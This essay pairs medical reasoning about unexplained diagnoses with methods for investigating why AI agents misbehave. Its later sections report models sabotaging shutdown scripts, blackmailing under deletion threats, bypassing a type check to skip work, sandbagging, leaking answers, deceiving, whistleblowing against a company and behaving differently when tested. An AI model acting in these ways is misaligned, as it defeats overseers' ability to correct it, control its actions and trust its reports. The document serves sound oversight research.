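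Middleton, Shwe and colleagues tested the network on 23 teaching cases in the second part of *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*. When they replaced the individual leaks with one value for every finding, 1 in 100,000, the program ranked the correct disease significantly lower. Giving every disease the same prior made no significant difference. This suggests that a rough estimate of what the residual predicts, made separately for each finding, can matter more than good priors. However, the single value was about 180 times smaller than the average leak, so part of the drop in ranking may have come from the leak being too low rather than uniform.

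The researchers started with 62 teaching cases and dropped 21 of them (34%) because the diagnosis was missing from one of the two knowledge bases they were comparing. Teaching cases favour unusual diseases, so the share of missing diagnoses is presumably lower among ordinary patients. But the program's accuracy applies only to patients whose disease was in its knowledge base.

### What happens to unexplained stomach pain

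A leak deals with one finding at a time, but doctors have also learned what a whole residual category looks like. The best example is "non-specific abdominal pain", the label for acute stomach pain that has no apparent cause after the usual examination and tests.

In 1971, Tim de Dombal and his team at the General Infirmary in Leeds tested a computer program on 304 patients admitted with acute abdominal pain. The final diagnosis was non-specific pain for 149 of them (49%) and appendicitis for 85. The program used Bayes' rule, and according to a commentary by Hasman, its probabilities for seven conditions, including non-specific pain, came from real patients. The team had in effect given "no cause found" a likelihood by counting how often such patients had each symptom.

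The program was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. It diagnosed non-specific pain 137 times and was right 136 times. The doctors mistook non-specific pain for appendicitis in 27 patients, while the program did so in six.

Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using "Estimates" Provided by Clinicians*, compared two versions of the program on 472 further patients. One used the records of 600 earlier patients, and the other used six doctors' estimates of the probabilities. The version that used the records was more accurate, which is a reason to distrust any likelihood an investigator supplies from intuition.

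The Leeds program had a second residual, made up of eight patients whose conditions, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, were not among its seven diagnoses. The program was bound to get them wrong. Doctors see the first residual, non-specific pain, every day and can describe it, but the eight "others" had nothing in common except their absence from the list.

Later studies followed patients with non-specific pain after they went home. *Prognosis of acute nonspecific abdominal pain*, by Jess, Bjerregaard and colleagues, followed 230 of them for five years. Of the 198 who were alive and could be traced, 77% had no further symptoms, and 14 went back to hospital with acute pain, five of whom had appendicitis. Eleven patients had died, one of them from a cause related to the original symptoms.

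Ravn-Christensen, Qvist and colleagues (2019), in *Pathology is common in subsequent visits after admission for non-specific abdominal pain*, used Denmark's national records to follow 390 patients from a Copenhagen hospital. Within three months, 64 (16%) had returned with abdominal pain, and 25 (6% of the total) then received a specific diagnosis, most often gallstones or another bile duct problem. Those 25 typically returned within four days, compared with about 13 days for patients who still had no diagnosis on their return, so causes the hospital had missed tended to emerge quickly.

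None of the Copenhagen patients died or turned out to have cancer, but their median age was 32, and the researchers had excluded anyone with a cancer diagnosis or a scheduled check-up. *Presentation of cancer to hospital as 'acute abdominal pain'* (de Dombal, Matharu and colleagues, 1980) reports that among 5,675 patients in England, Scotland and Denmark, 10% of those over 50 with non-specific pain had cancer. *Why Do Surgeons Miss Malignancies in Patients with Acute Abdominal Pain?* reports that of 66 patients who had abdominal cancer a year after admission, doctors had sent 37 home without detecting it. Non-specific pain was one of the most common labels they had been given.

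So the same two-word label predicts a quick recovery in a 25-year-old and a one-in-ten chance of cancer in a 60-year-old. Averaging the two would mislead either patient's doctor.

### Fevers that nobody explains

In 1961, two American doctors defined fever of unknown origin as a temperature above 38.3°C on several occasions, for more than three weeks, with no diagnosis after a week of hospital investigation. In their series of 100 patients, seven never received a diagnosis. In several European series since the 1990s, between 30% and 50% of patients have gone undiagnosed.

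The share of fevers of unknown origin that stay undiagnosed rose in those years because scans and blood tests now catch most infections and cancers before a fever has lasted the three weeks needed to qualify, leaving the difficult cases. The size of a residual therefore depends on how good the earlier tests were, and a share measured with one set of tests does not carry over to another. If AI companies get better at screening out misread instructions, a larger share of the incidents that reach an investigator may be unexplained, even if the models have not changed.

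Doctors in Leuven, Belgium, followed 61 patients who left hospital with an unexplained fever. Twelve later received a diagnosis, most of them within two months. Another 31 became free of symptoms in hospital or soon afterwards. The other 18 had fevers that lasted or returned for months or years, though more than half of them eventually recovered. Six patients died, but only two of them from the illness that had caused the fever.

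This record shows that patients whose illness stays unexplained mostly recover, which supports waiting over treating without a diagnosis. An AI company could build a similar record by listing the incidents it failed to explain and noting whether the behaviour recurred and whether anyone later found the cause. A fever can go away on its own, but a trained model stays the same until somebody retrains it, so if the behaviour does not recur, that may mean only that the circumstances have not come up again.

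### Treating "unknown" as one disease

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. In about a quarter of these cases, doctors can't find where the clot came from. In 2014 a group of stroke specialists proposed a narrower category, embolic stroke of undetermined source (ESUS), for strokes that seemed to be caused by a clot from an unidentified source elsewhere in the body.

They had a particular origin in mind. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, lets clots form in the heart, and it can come and go without anyone noticing. Anticoagulants, drugs that hinder clotting, prevent far more strokes than aspirin does in patients with atrial fibrillation. If hidden heart clots caused most ESUS, anticoagulants should help ESUS patients as a group, and doctors would not need to find the source in each one. Three large trials randomly assigned patients to an anticoagulant or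 to aspirin:

| Trial | Patients | Anticoagulant | Yearly rate of new strokes on the anticoagulant | On aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVIGATE ESUS (2018) | 7,213 | Rivaroxaban | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| RE-SPECT ESUS (2019) | 5,390 | Dabigatran | 4.1% | 4.8% |
| ARCADIA (2024) | 1,015 | Apixaban | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The NAVIGATE figures include a few clots in other parts of the body. The organisers stopped that trial early because rivaroxaban showed no benefit and caused more major bleeding (1.8% of patients a year, compared with 0.7% on aspirin). The difference in RE-SPECT favoured dabigatran but could have been due to chance. ARCADIA's organisers tried to improve on both trials by enrolling only patients with signs of a diseased left atrium, the heart chamber where these clots usually form. They also stopped early, after 40 new strokes in each group.

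The most likely explanation is that ESUS is a mixture of strokes with different causes. Some came from hidden atrial fibrillation, others from fatty deposits in arteries that were not narrow enough to count as a cause, and others from elsewhere. Suppose one patient in five had a clot from the heart, and the drug prevented 60% of new strokes in those patients and none in the rest. The total would fall by 12%, but NAVIGATE recorded only about 330 new strokes and clots, too few to tell a 12% reduction from none at all. A drug that worked well for one patient in five would have looked ineffective, and the other four would have risked bleeding without benefit.

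Later subgroup analyses are only suggestive. In NAVIGATE, the few hundred patients with a clearly enlarged left atrium had strokes at a rate of 1.7% a year on rivaroxaban and 6.5% on aspirin. In RE-SPECT, patients aged 75 and over seemed to benefit from dabigatran. But if researchers examine enough subgroups, some will show a benefit by chance, and ARCADIA, which selected patients in advance for signs of a diseased atrium, found no effect. Patients could qualify for ARCADIA without an enlarged atrium, though, so it is still unclear whether anticoagulants help patients with very large atria.

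Some unexplained strokes did turn out to have their own treatment. About a quarter of people have a small hole between the upper chambers of the heart, and a clot can pass through it to the brain. In trials on patients who were mostly under 60 and had no other identified cause, closing the hole with a small device roughly halved the rate of new strokes. It did not help patients whose other risk factors suggested that the hole was there by coincidence. These trials tested a specific cause within the residual, whereas the ESUS trials tested the residual as a whole.

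### Measuring a leak for an AI system

For an AI agent, the leak is how often the alarming behaviour appears when no candidate cause is present. An investigator can estimate it in two ways, each suited to a different question.

One way to estimate the leak is to rerun the same model with the candidate causes removed. For the deleted monitoring code, this would mean an unambiguous instruction, no error messages, no files that read like a story about a rebellious AI, and nothing the agent could gain by escaping the monitor. If the agent still deletes the code in 8% of runs, the leak is 0.08. The other way is to run different models in the original scenario. The best comparison is an earlier version of the same model, from before the training stage the investigator suspects.

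An unlisted goal that the model acquired in training could still affect its behavior in the stripped-down runs, but the comparison models probably wouldn't have it. If the model deletes the code in 8% of these runs and the comparison models do so in 0.5%, something specific to this model that is not on the list accounts for most of the deletions. If all the models delete it in about 8% of runs, the cause is more likely to be the scenario or something they all learned.

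Palisade Research, which ran the original tests of whether models would let themselves be shut down, reported figures of the second kind in 2025. It ran each model 100 times with an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's Codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown mechanism 12 times, o3 seven times and o4-mini once, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 never did. That pattern suggests a cause in OpenAI's training. But when Palisade left out the explicit instruction, Claude sabotaged the mechanism three times and Gemini nine times. A leak measured with one prompt does not apply to another, much as QMR-DT needed separate leaks for a fast heartbeat and a positive blood culture.

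A low rate of a behavior is a leak only if none of the candidate causes was present. Claude Opus 4.1's remaining 18% rate of blackmail is not a leak, because the model still faced deletion in those runs, and self-preservation was one of the candidates. Measuring the leak for blackmail would require runs with no threat of deletion and no other reason to blackmail anyone. Similarly, agents did harmful things after an ordinary error message in about two thirds of the *Agent Meltdowns* runs, and to find the leak an investigator needs the rate for the same tasks without the error.

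A behaviour that never appears in the baseline runs still has a leak above zero. After n runs without it, the true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Zero deletions in 30 runs are compatible with a leak as high as 10%, and zero in 100 runs with one as high as 3%. Showing that the leak is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

The difference can change the investigator's conclusion. Suppose the investigator starts with a 1% probability that the agent has a concealed aim, and thinks such an aim would lead to the deletion half the time. One deletion raises the probability of the aim to 34% if the leak is 1 in 100, and to 98% if it is 1 in 10,000. A few dozen baseline runs cannot distinguish between those two leaks.

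A company whose agent runs a million sessions should expect about 100 deletions from a leak of 1 in 10,000, so one deletion somewhere among them is much weaker evidence about a concealed aim than the total number is. If a concealed aim led to deletion in half of all sessions, the company would have seen hundreds of thousands of deletions. If it has seen only about 100, either the aim does not exist or it operates only in rare circumstances. An investigator who still suspects the aim has to argue for the second possibility and look for evidence of it.

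### A range instead of a rival goal

The residual includes goals nobody has thought of as well as confusion, so it doesn't definitely predict that a clearer instruction will stop the behaviour. Confusion alone does predict this, but some of the other goals would survive a clearer instruction. That prediction is therefore unjustified when people replace the residual with a single representative, usually confusion because it has explained so many published cases. The ESUS specialists did much the same when they treated hidden heart clots as the explanation for a whole category.

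A baseline rate helps with the behaviour that started the investigation, but each later test also needs a likelihood for the residual. The investigator usually has no baseline for that, so giving a range is more honest than making a single guess. Suppose an agent has copied a customer database to an outside server. The investigator gives a misread instruction a probability of 50%, a concealed aim 20% and the residual 30%. The investigator then clarifies the instruction, and the copying stops. This result would be 95% likely if the agent had misread the instruction and 30% likely if it had a concealed aim. For the residual, anything from 10% to 90% seems possible.

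| Hypothesis | If the residual makes the result 10% likely | If it makes it 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | 84% | 59% |
| Concealed aim | 11% | 7% |
| Residual | 5% | 34% |

The probability of the concealed aim is at most 11% whichever figure is right, so the investigator can report that it has become less likely. Whether the misreading explains the incident is much less certain, because its probability could be 84% or 59%. If the investigator had treated the residual as another form of confusion, they would have had only the right-hand column and would have understated what the test showed about the instruction. If they had ignored the residual, they would have put the misreading at 89%, higher than in either column.

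An analyst can also narrow a range by splitting off any part of the residual that has its own record, as doctors did with patients over 50 who had unexplained pain. If a company finds that unexplained incidents during long sessions usually don't recur, but those involving access to passwords usually do, it has two residuals with different likelihoods. The remaining unexplained incidents, which have no record, should keep the wide range.

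## Testing candidates and the limits of elimination

A baseline rate is how often a behaviour appears without any of the listed causes. To find out which listed cause produced the behaviour, investigators often rule out candidates until one is left. Each elimination makes the surviving candidate more probable, but it also makes the residual category more probable.

### What elimination does to the residual

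In the first worked example of the deleted monitoring code, the agent had a 50% probability of trying to speed up the program, a 25% probability of trying to escape monitoring, and a 25% probability of something else. Suppose the investigator then proves that speed was not the goal. Under Bayes' rule, the other two explanations keep their relative odds, so escape and the residual both rise to 50%. Concluding that the agent was trying to escape because it wasn't trying to speed up the program would ignore half of the remaining probability.

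A longer list helps less than one might expect. If six candidates have 15% each and the residual has 10%, and tests rule out five of the six, then:

P(survivor) = S ÷ (S + R) = 15 ÷ (15 + 10) = 60%

Ruling out rivals can raise the survivor's probability to at most S/(S + R), where S and R are the probabilities of the survivor and the residual before the elimination, because it doesn't change the ratio between them. If somebody drew up the list in an afternoon, the residual might deserve 40% and the six candidates 10% each. Ruling out five would then leave the survivor at 20% and the residual at 80%.

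Few tests rule a candidate out completely. If each of the five tests in the first example left its candidate with a tenth of its probability, the surviving candidate would have a probability of 46%, not 60%.

To get past the limit, the investigator needs a result that is more likely if the survivor is true than if something unlisted is. Suppose a result is 90% likely under the survivor and between 10% and 50% likely under the residual. After five clean eliminations, that result would raise the survivor's probability from 60% to between 73% and 93%. One such result can therefore raise it more than several further eliminations would.

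### A diagnosis that doctors used to reach by exclusion

Some patients have a weak leg, a tremor or seizures without any damage to the brain or nerves that would cause them. Doctors now call this functional neurological disorder, formerly hysteria or conversion disorder. The symptoms are real, and the patients do not produce them on purpose.

For much of the twentieth century, doctors diagnosed hysteria by elimination. If a patient's reflexes and X-rays were normal, they concluded that the patient had hysteria. In 1965 the psychiatrist Eliot Slater, who called the diagnosis "a disguise for ignorance", followed up 85 patients diagnosed with hysteria at a London neurological hospital and found that many of them had another disease.

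Doctors now look for positive signs, which are findings that functional disorder predicts and other diseases do not. The best known is Hoover's sign, which the American doctor Charles Hoover described in 1908. When someone lying on their back lifts one leg against resistance, the other heel automatically presses down into the bed. To test for the sign, the doctor puts a hand under the heel of the weak leg and asks the patient to press down, then asks them to lift the good leg against resistance. In functional weakness, the weak leg presses feebly the first time but with normal strength the second, when the patient's attention is on the other leg. After a stroke, the leg would be weak both times.

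Doctors in Edinburgh looked for the sign in people with suspected strokes. They found it in five of the eight patients whose leg weakness was functional and in none of the 116 whose weakness had another cause. Only eight patients had functional weakness, and the doctors knew the rest of each case when they did the test, which may have influenced them. Even so, the figures suggest that finding the sign is strong evidence for the diagnosis, while its absence is only weak evidence against it, since three of the eight didn't have it.

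The American Psychiatric Association changed its diagnostic manual accordingly in 2013. The fourth edition had required that medical investigation fail to explain the symptom fully, that stress or conflict come before it, and that the patient not be faking. The fifth edition instead requires clinical findings that are incompatible with recognised neurological or medical conditions. It made preceding stress or conflict optional and dropped the requirement about faking. Doctors must still check that no other disorder explains the symptom better, but this is no longer enough for a diagnosis.

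In 2005, Jon Stone, a neurologist in Edinburgh, and his colleagues pooled 27 studies that had followed 1,466 patients with the diagnosis. The diagnosis had proved wrong in 29% of patients in the studies from the 1950s, 17% in those from the 1960s and 4% in those from each later decade. A later Scottish study followed about 1,000 patients whose symptoms did not seem to be explained by disease. After a year and a half, four (0.4%) had an unexpected disease that could have caused the original symptoms.

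The error rate had already fallen to 4% some forty years before the manual changed, so the improvement can't be credited to the manual's use of positive signs. Stone and his colleagues thought better-run studies were the most likely reason for the fall. Still, the figures show that doctors can now make this diagnosis about as safely as many others. Avoiding the diagnosis can also harm patients. In a German series of patients with functional seizures, the right diagnosis took about seven years on average, and doctors often treat such patients for epilepsy in the meantime.

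Some traditional positive signs turned out to be useless for diagnosis. Textbooks taught that patients with hysteria were strangely unconcerned about their symptoms. Stone's group pooled the studies in 2006 and found this lack of concern in 21% of patients with functional symptoms and 29% of patients with other diseases.

A model's written reasoning can mislead investigators in the same way. A passage about self-preservation just before an act of blackmail can look like a positive sign even if it had little influence on the act. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites experiments by Macar and colleagues in which such sentences had a negligible effect on how often models blackmailed anyone. The absence of such a passage is not reassuring either. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of 35 scenarios for testing whether agents turn against the people they work for, Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6%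 of runs when it had both a threat to respond to and an opportunity to misbehave, but only 30% of its responses contained full strategic reasoning.

### Safety arguments built from doubts

Engineers who must convince a regulator that a system is safe write an assurance case, a structured argument from the evidence to that claim. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposed building the case around reasons to doubt it. In their method, eliminative argumentation, engineers list what could make the claim false, what could be wrong with the evidence, and why the claim might not follow even if the evidence is sound. They then try to remove each doubt and record which ones remain.

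Suppose an investigator claims that an agent deleted its monitor because it misread a clean-up instruction. The claim would be false if the agent also deleted the monitor without that instruction. The evidence would be faulty if the investigator had rerun the case on a newer version of the model. Even if the deletions stop once someone rewrites the instruction, the agent may have understood the original and used it as an excuse.

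Goodenough and his colleagues express confidence as a count, such as three doubts removed out of five. The count shows how many doubts remain, but it can mislead. If someone on the team thinks of a sixth doubt, the count falls to three out of six, although the team now knows more than before. A team that lists only easy doubts can reach five out of five. The count also gives trivial and fatal doubts equal weight and leaves out doubts that nobody raised.

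Since 2020, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have tried to correct this with a framework called Assurance 2.0. They keep the record of doubts but also require a positive argument for the claim, and whoever writes the case must judge whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept. They weigh evidence by how well it separates the claim from its opposite, so a test that the system would pass whether or not it was safe counts for little. The opposite of the claim still includes everything nobody has thought of, so they, like everyone else, can't say how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. But their rule makes engineers ask what result they would have expected if they were wrong, which is also a useful question for an AI investigator.

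### Model forensics

Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda have made the most direct attempt to test explanations of AI behaviour this way. For their paper *Model Incrimination*, they built six simulated tasks, or environments, in which models do something alarming for unclear reasons. They wanted environments where nothing in the prompt pushes the model towards the bad action, the user's wishes are clear, and the model has a legitimate way to do the task. A companion post, *Why did my model do that?*, covers cases of whistleblowing, deception about sabotaged tests, cheating and sandbagging.

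The researchers first read the model's written reasoning to collect hypotheses about its motive, then test them by changing the prompt or the environment and rerunning the task. Because nobody knows the true motive, their standard of proof is agreement between independent experiments.

In the whistleblowing case, a model had to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main customer was a government agency in Myanmar that used the product to watch an ethnic minority. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, blew the whistle in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the legal review with a mundane one, Kimi never did. DeepSeek v3.2 never blew the whistle even with the original review, so something in Kimi must be part of the cause.

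Kimi's reasoning suggested several motives, including ethical objections, a legal duty to disclose, concern for the investors, concern for the company's reputation, and a belief that the files implied an instruction to speak up. Removing the ethically troubling content cut the rate from 65% to 35%. Changes aimed at the legal risk or the investors cut it by about ten percentage points each, and the change aimed at the company's reputation had almost no effect. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several of the main factors together.

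That 3% is a rough check on whether the list of motives is complete. If an important motive were missing, the whistleblowing should have continued at a noticeable rate. The check is rough because removing so much may have left Kimi with little to blow the whistle about.

Kimi's own account of its motives was less useful. When Kimi justified its actions, it endorsed many motives at once, and the ethical motive, which had the largest effect, was not the one it mentioned most often.

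The researchers also varied who would receive the email. Kimi disclosed the problem to the company's board in 88% of runs, to a reporter in 29%, to a regulator in 23% and to the company's landlords in 11%. The researchers conclude that whether the recipient had money at stake affected disclosure. A concern for confidentiality could also explain part of this order, because the legal review was marked as internal and a board, unlike a landlord, is entitled to see internal documents.

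DeepSeek R1's deception, which the investigators traced to a goal of staying consistent with its earlier behaviour, depended on small details. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Why did my model do that?*, a reader points out that two sentences in the environment switched R1 between treating the earlier instance as itself and treating it as another agent. The same reader reports that runs of the cheating case, in which a model has to find a secret number, fell into two groups, one that cheated about 80% of the time and one that almost never did. How much the model reasoned about its own reasoning in the first few paragraphs, before taking any action, determined a run's group.

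The reader concludes that how the reasoning happened to start determined the pattern, so the runs did not reveal an underlying motive. That is a fair objection to asking "what did the model want?" in this case. But a company deciding whether to use the model would expect the same mix of honest and dishonest sessions under either explanation. The explanations differ on what would help, because if the reader is right, changing how the reasoning starts would change how often the model cheats.

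For the sandbagging case, the warning-shot post suggests why R1 mistook a document about the consequences of high scores for an instruction to do badly. Nearly everything in a model's training environment is relevant to the task, so models may learn to treat any surprising document as something they should act on. This explanation is plausible and testable. If it is right, models should make the same mistake with other kinds of document.

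*Model Incrimination* also reports that frontier models are strategic when they reward hack (get a high score by exploiting the way a task is marked), whereas weaker models are not. An investigator who has established why a weaker model reward hacks therefore can't assume that a frontier model does so for the same reason.

### The model that avoided work

The shortcut case shows the method most clearly. The researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check for type errors (a common kind of programming mistake) to a software library and then save its work. The library already contained many type errors, so the check blocked the save. Kimi could either fix them all or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, and its reasoning included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

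The researchers first asked whether Kimi was avoiding effort or mistakenly believed that it shouldn't fix the errors. If it was avoiding effort, it should have cheated less as the number of errors fell, and its cheating rate did fall smoothly. If it held the mistaken belief, it should sometimes have said so when the researchers put the question in the third person, but it never did.

They then asked whether Kimi knew that the user would object. A model that knows this has a reason to hide what it did. The researchers let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, with a narrow option that would miss the shortcut and a broad one that would reveal it. Kimi did not choose the narrow option more often after cheating than after doing the work properly. In the form that Goodenough and his colleagues use, the case looks like this:

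| Doubt about "Kimi took the shortcut to avoid effort" | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| It believed that the errors should stay | It never said so when asked in the third person | Removed |
| The amount of work made no difference | Cheating fell smoothly as the errors became fewer | Removed |
| It also knew the user would object | It did not try to limit the review after cheating | Open |

The last doubt remains because the test could have failed for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Kimi may have suspected a test, failed to understand the choice of reviews, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it. The researchers conclude that the laziness was real and that they found no substantial evidence of misalignment, but they add that they could easily be wrong.

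They advise other investigators to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, unless they have shown that the test can succeed. An investigator could, for example, first instruct a model to cheat and conceal it, and check that it picks the narrow review. If it does, an ordinary model's failure to pick that review is stronger evidence of innocence than it would be without this control.

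### What the method depends on

An investigator needs to be able to rerun the incident. The warning-shot post recommends keeping at least the full message history and a copy of the files, but if the agent used live websites, the pages it saw may have since changed. A change to the environment may also remove only part of the factor it targets, or affect something else at the same time. For example, if removing a threat also makes a scenario less like a thriller, the investigator can't tell which of the two changes mattered.

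*AM-Bench* has this problem on a larger scale. Its ten models almost never misbehaved when the researchers removed both the threat and the opportunity, and the paper concludes that agentic misalignment does not arise spontaneously. The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a model with no opportunity can't misbehave whatever its goal is. A model that was playing along with a dramatic story would also have stopped misbehaving once the drama was removed.

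Written reasoning matters even more here than in ordinary monitoring, because investigators get their list of candidates from it. The warning-shot post credits Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, with the point that a perfect tool for answering yes-or-no questions about a model would not be enough, because the investigator would still have to know which questions to ask. If future models write down less of their reasoning, or reason in a form that people can't read, the residual will grow. In one of the post's examples, Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results after seeing defamatory material about Anthropic. It turned out that the model had mistaken the material for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in what a model reads, and had been trained to ignore such attacks. Few people would have thought of that explanation without reading the transcript.

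Agreement between experiments is stronger evidence when the experiments are independent. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of 10%, and five tests each give a result that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If the tests are independent, the posterior is 96%. If all five rely on the model not suspecting a test, and it did suspect one, they may provide little more evidence than a single test, which would give a posterior of about 25%.

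### Models that resisted being shut down

The best-known re-examination concerns Palisade Research's 2025 experiments. The models solved mathematics problems one at a time, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a warning that requesting the next problem would start a script to shut down the machine. Some models disabled the script, which looked like self-preservation.

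The models' resistance to shutdown disappeared when Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, made clear that the shutdown had priority over unfinished problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes two further changes that eliminated the resistance in the three leading models they tested. One was telling the models that they could let the shutdown happen by asking for the next problem. The other was telling them that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and install a more capable system.

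The best evidence against self-preservation is that the models stopped resisting when they were told they would be replaced. A model trying to survive should resist more when it learns that it is about to be wiped. A test is more informative when the two explanations predict opposite results than when only the innocent explanation makes a prediction.

According to Thorstad, later experiments by Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models. The three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when nothing in the prompt told them to accept it. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this rate to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the prompt added that it should accept shutdown even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% only when the prompt said that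 the shutdown instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Schlatter and colleagues conclude that resistance to shutdown can be hard to eliminate in some systems. Thorstad replies that the problem lies mostly with one of the thirteen models, on one task where neither shutting down nor avoiding shutdown would do significant harm. He adds that a single study can't support broad claims about future AI, but accepts that developers should make shutdown requests clear and give reasons for them.

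Both sides have a point, and Grok 4's goal is still unclear from the experiments. If Grok 4 had only been unsure whether the shutdown applied to unfinished work, the clarification should have cut its resistance by more than five points. Its behaviour also fits a strong tendency to finish the assigned task, which only an explicit ranking of instructions overrides. Such a tendency is neither confusion nor self-preservation. If it appeared across other tasks, it would be a goal in the sense used here, and a company would want to know about it.

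A model that misbehaves only when it has an excuse would stop when researchers clarified the instruction, because clarification removes the excuse. Stopping therefore does not by itself show that the model had misunderstood. In another of the warning-shot post's ten cases, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt to help an older model solve mathematics problems, and it copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the researchers made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The post takes the change as evidence of poor judgement, but a deliberate cheat might also stop if it had to report on itself after every turn.

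### Concealment and test awareness

Medicine and engineering offer less help when the system under investigation may behave differently because of the investigation. A cracked valve does not hide its crack from the inspector. As AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains, testing for misalignment is harder than testing for capability, because the tester must find out whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance, and not just what it can do. (AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.)

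The closest medical parallel is feigned illness. Hoover's sign shows that a leg is stronger than it seemed, but it can't show whether the patient is faking, because someone pretending to be weak may also press down without thinking. Doctors could seldom prove that a patient was not pretending, which is one reason the American manual dropped the requirement to do so.

Psychologists have a better way to detect feigned memory loss. They show the patient 50 pictures, then show 50 pairs and ask which picture in each pair the patient has seen before. Someone who remembers nothing should still get about 25 right by guessing. The chance of getting 15 or fewer right by guessing is about 3 in 1,000, so a patient who does has almost certainly recognised many of the pictures and avoided them. Similarly, a language model that scores far below chance on a multiple-choice test has almost certainly recognised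 many of the correct answers and avoided them. Most people who fake memory loss don't score this badly, so a score near chance doesn't rule out faking.

Models that underperform on purpose are hard to detect. AISI ran a game in which one team built models that hid their abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and another team tried to detect them. Methods that relied only on the models' answers were largely ineffective. Measurements of the models' internal activity helped but were fragile and sometimes missed the deception. Further training on similar tasks also showed promise. Most outside evaluators don't have the access that these better methods need. AISI points out that a model that had to work out for itself when to underperform might be easier to catch than one with a password, so the game may exaggerate the difficulty. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026)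 trained models not to confess to their planted behaviours, and these models have a similar limitation.

Test awareness can also bias the results in either direction. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, but the warning-shot post describes work by Lindner and colleagues on Gemini models that recognised which misbehaviour a scenario was testing for and deliberately did it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often took its tests for puzzles to solve by unconventional means, or for simulations without consequences. An investigator who learns that a model was aware of the test therefore doesn't know whether the measured rate of misbehaviour is too high or too low.

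Singh and his colleagues separate a model's awareness that its situation is artificial from its awareness of what the test is measuring. A model needs the second kind to know how to behave in order to pass. In the whistleblowing case, Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it blew the whistle about as often in those runs as in the others. This is reassuring only about the suspicions that Kimi wrote down. Anthropic found signs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that the model sometimes took its situation for a test without saying so.

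Doctors who suspect feigning also look at how the patient behaves outside the examination. If a man who can't raise his arm in the clinic lifts his suitcase onto a luggage rack, that is stronger evidence than another test in the clinic. Similarly, companies that keep logs of an AI agent's ordinary use can check whether the behaviour appears there and whether it varies as the explanation predicts. Investigators can also run a model that starts each session afresh through the same scenario a thousand times with one detail changed, which doctors can't do with a patient who remembers the last examination.

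### What each finding has to predict

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies attributing human-like misalignment to models need stronger evidence before people base critical safety decisions on them. Findings that a model's behavior has an innocent cause should meet the same standard, since a company can act on a false reassurance as easily as on a false alarm. Either kind of finding should rest on at least one result that its explanation predicted before the test and that would be less likely under the main alternatives, including a cause nobody has listed.

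An agent with a concealed aim should act on it in other scenarios where the aim applies, even ones that look nothing like the original incident, and should limit what reviewers see when it has something to hide. If an investigator finds neither behavior, using tests shown to detect both in a control model, the aim becomes less probable. A model that misread an instruction should often misread it in the same way when asked separately what the instruction requires. Kimi never did this with the type errors, so its shortcuts don't count as a mistake. If it had, there would have been positive evidence for the innocent explanation, just as Hoover's sign is positive evidence for functional weakness.

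Sometimes the tests confirm no predictions from either kind of explanation. The investigator may have ruled out scheming or confusion without finding any sign of the other. The report should then call the incident unexplained.

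## Deciding when to stop investigating

Investigators can nearly always think of another test, so someone has to decide when to stop. Doctors have counted how often wrong diagnoses involve premature closure, the mistake of stopping too early, and have tested ways to prevent it, with modest success.

### Premature closure in hospitals

The best-known figures come from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005), a study of 100 cases of diagnostic error drawn from autopsies, hospital quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the cases involved an injury, and 33 of those patients died.

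The researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and sorted the causes into three groups. No-fault causes include diseases that show themselves in an unusual way. System-related causes include poor communication between departments. Cognitive causes, as *Diagnostic errors by medical students* explains, are faulty knowledge, faulty data gathering and faulty synthesis (mistakes in putting the information together). Of the 100 cases, 7 had only no-fault causes, 19 had system-related but no cognitive causes, 28 had cognitive but no system-related causes, and 46 had both. Premature closure was the most common cause, and lack of knowledge was uncommon.

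All 100 cases were errors, though. The collection leaves out cases where a doctor settled quickly on the right diagnosis, so it can't show how often stopping early leads to a mistake. The researchers also found about six contributing factors per case, so a doctor who had kept an open mind might still have missed the disease.

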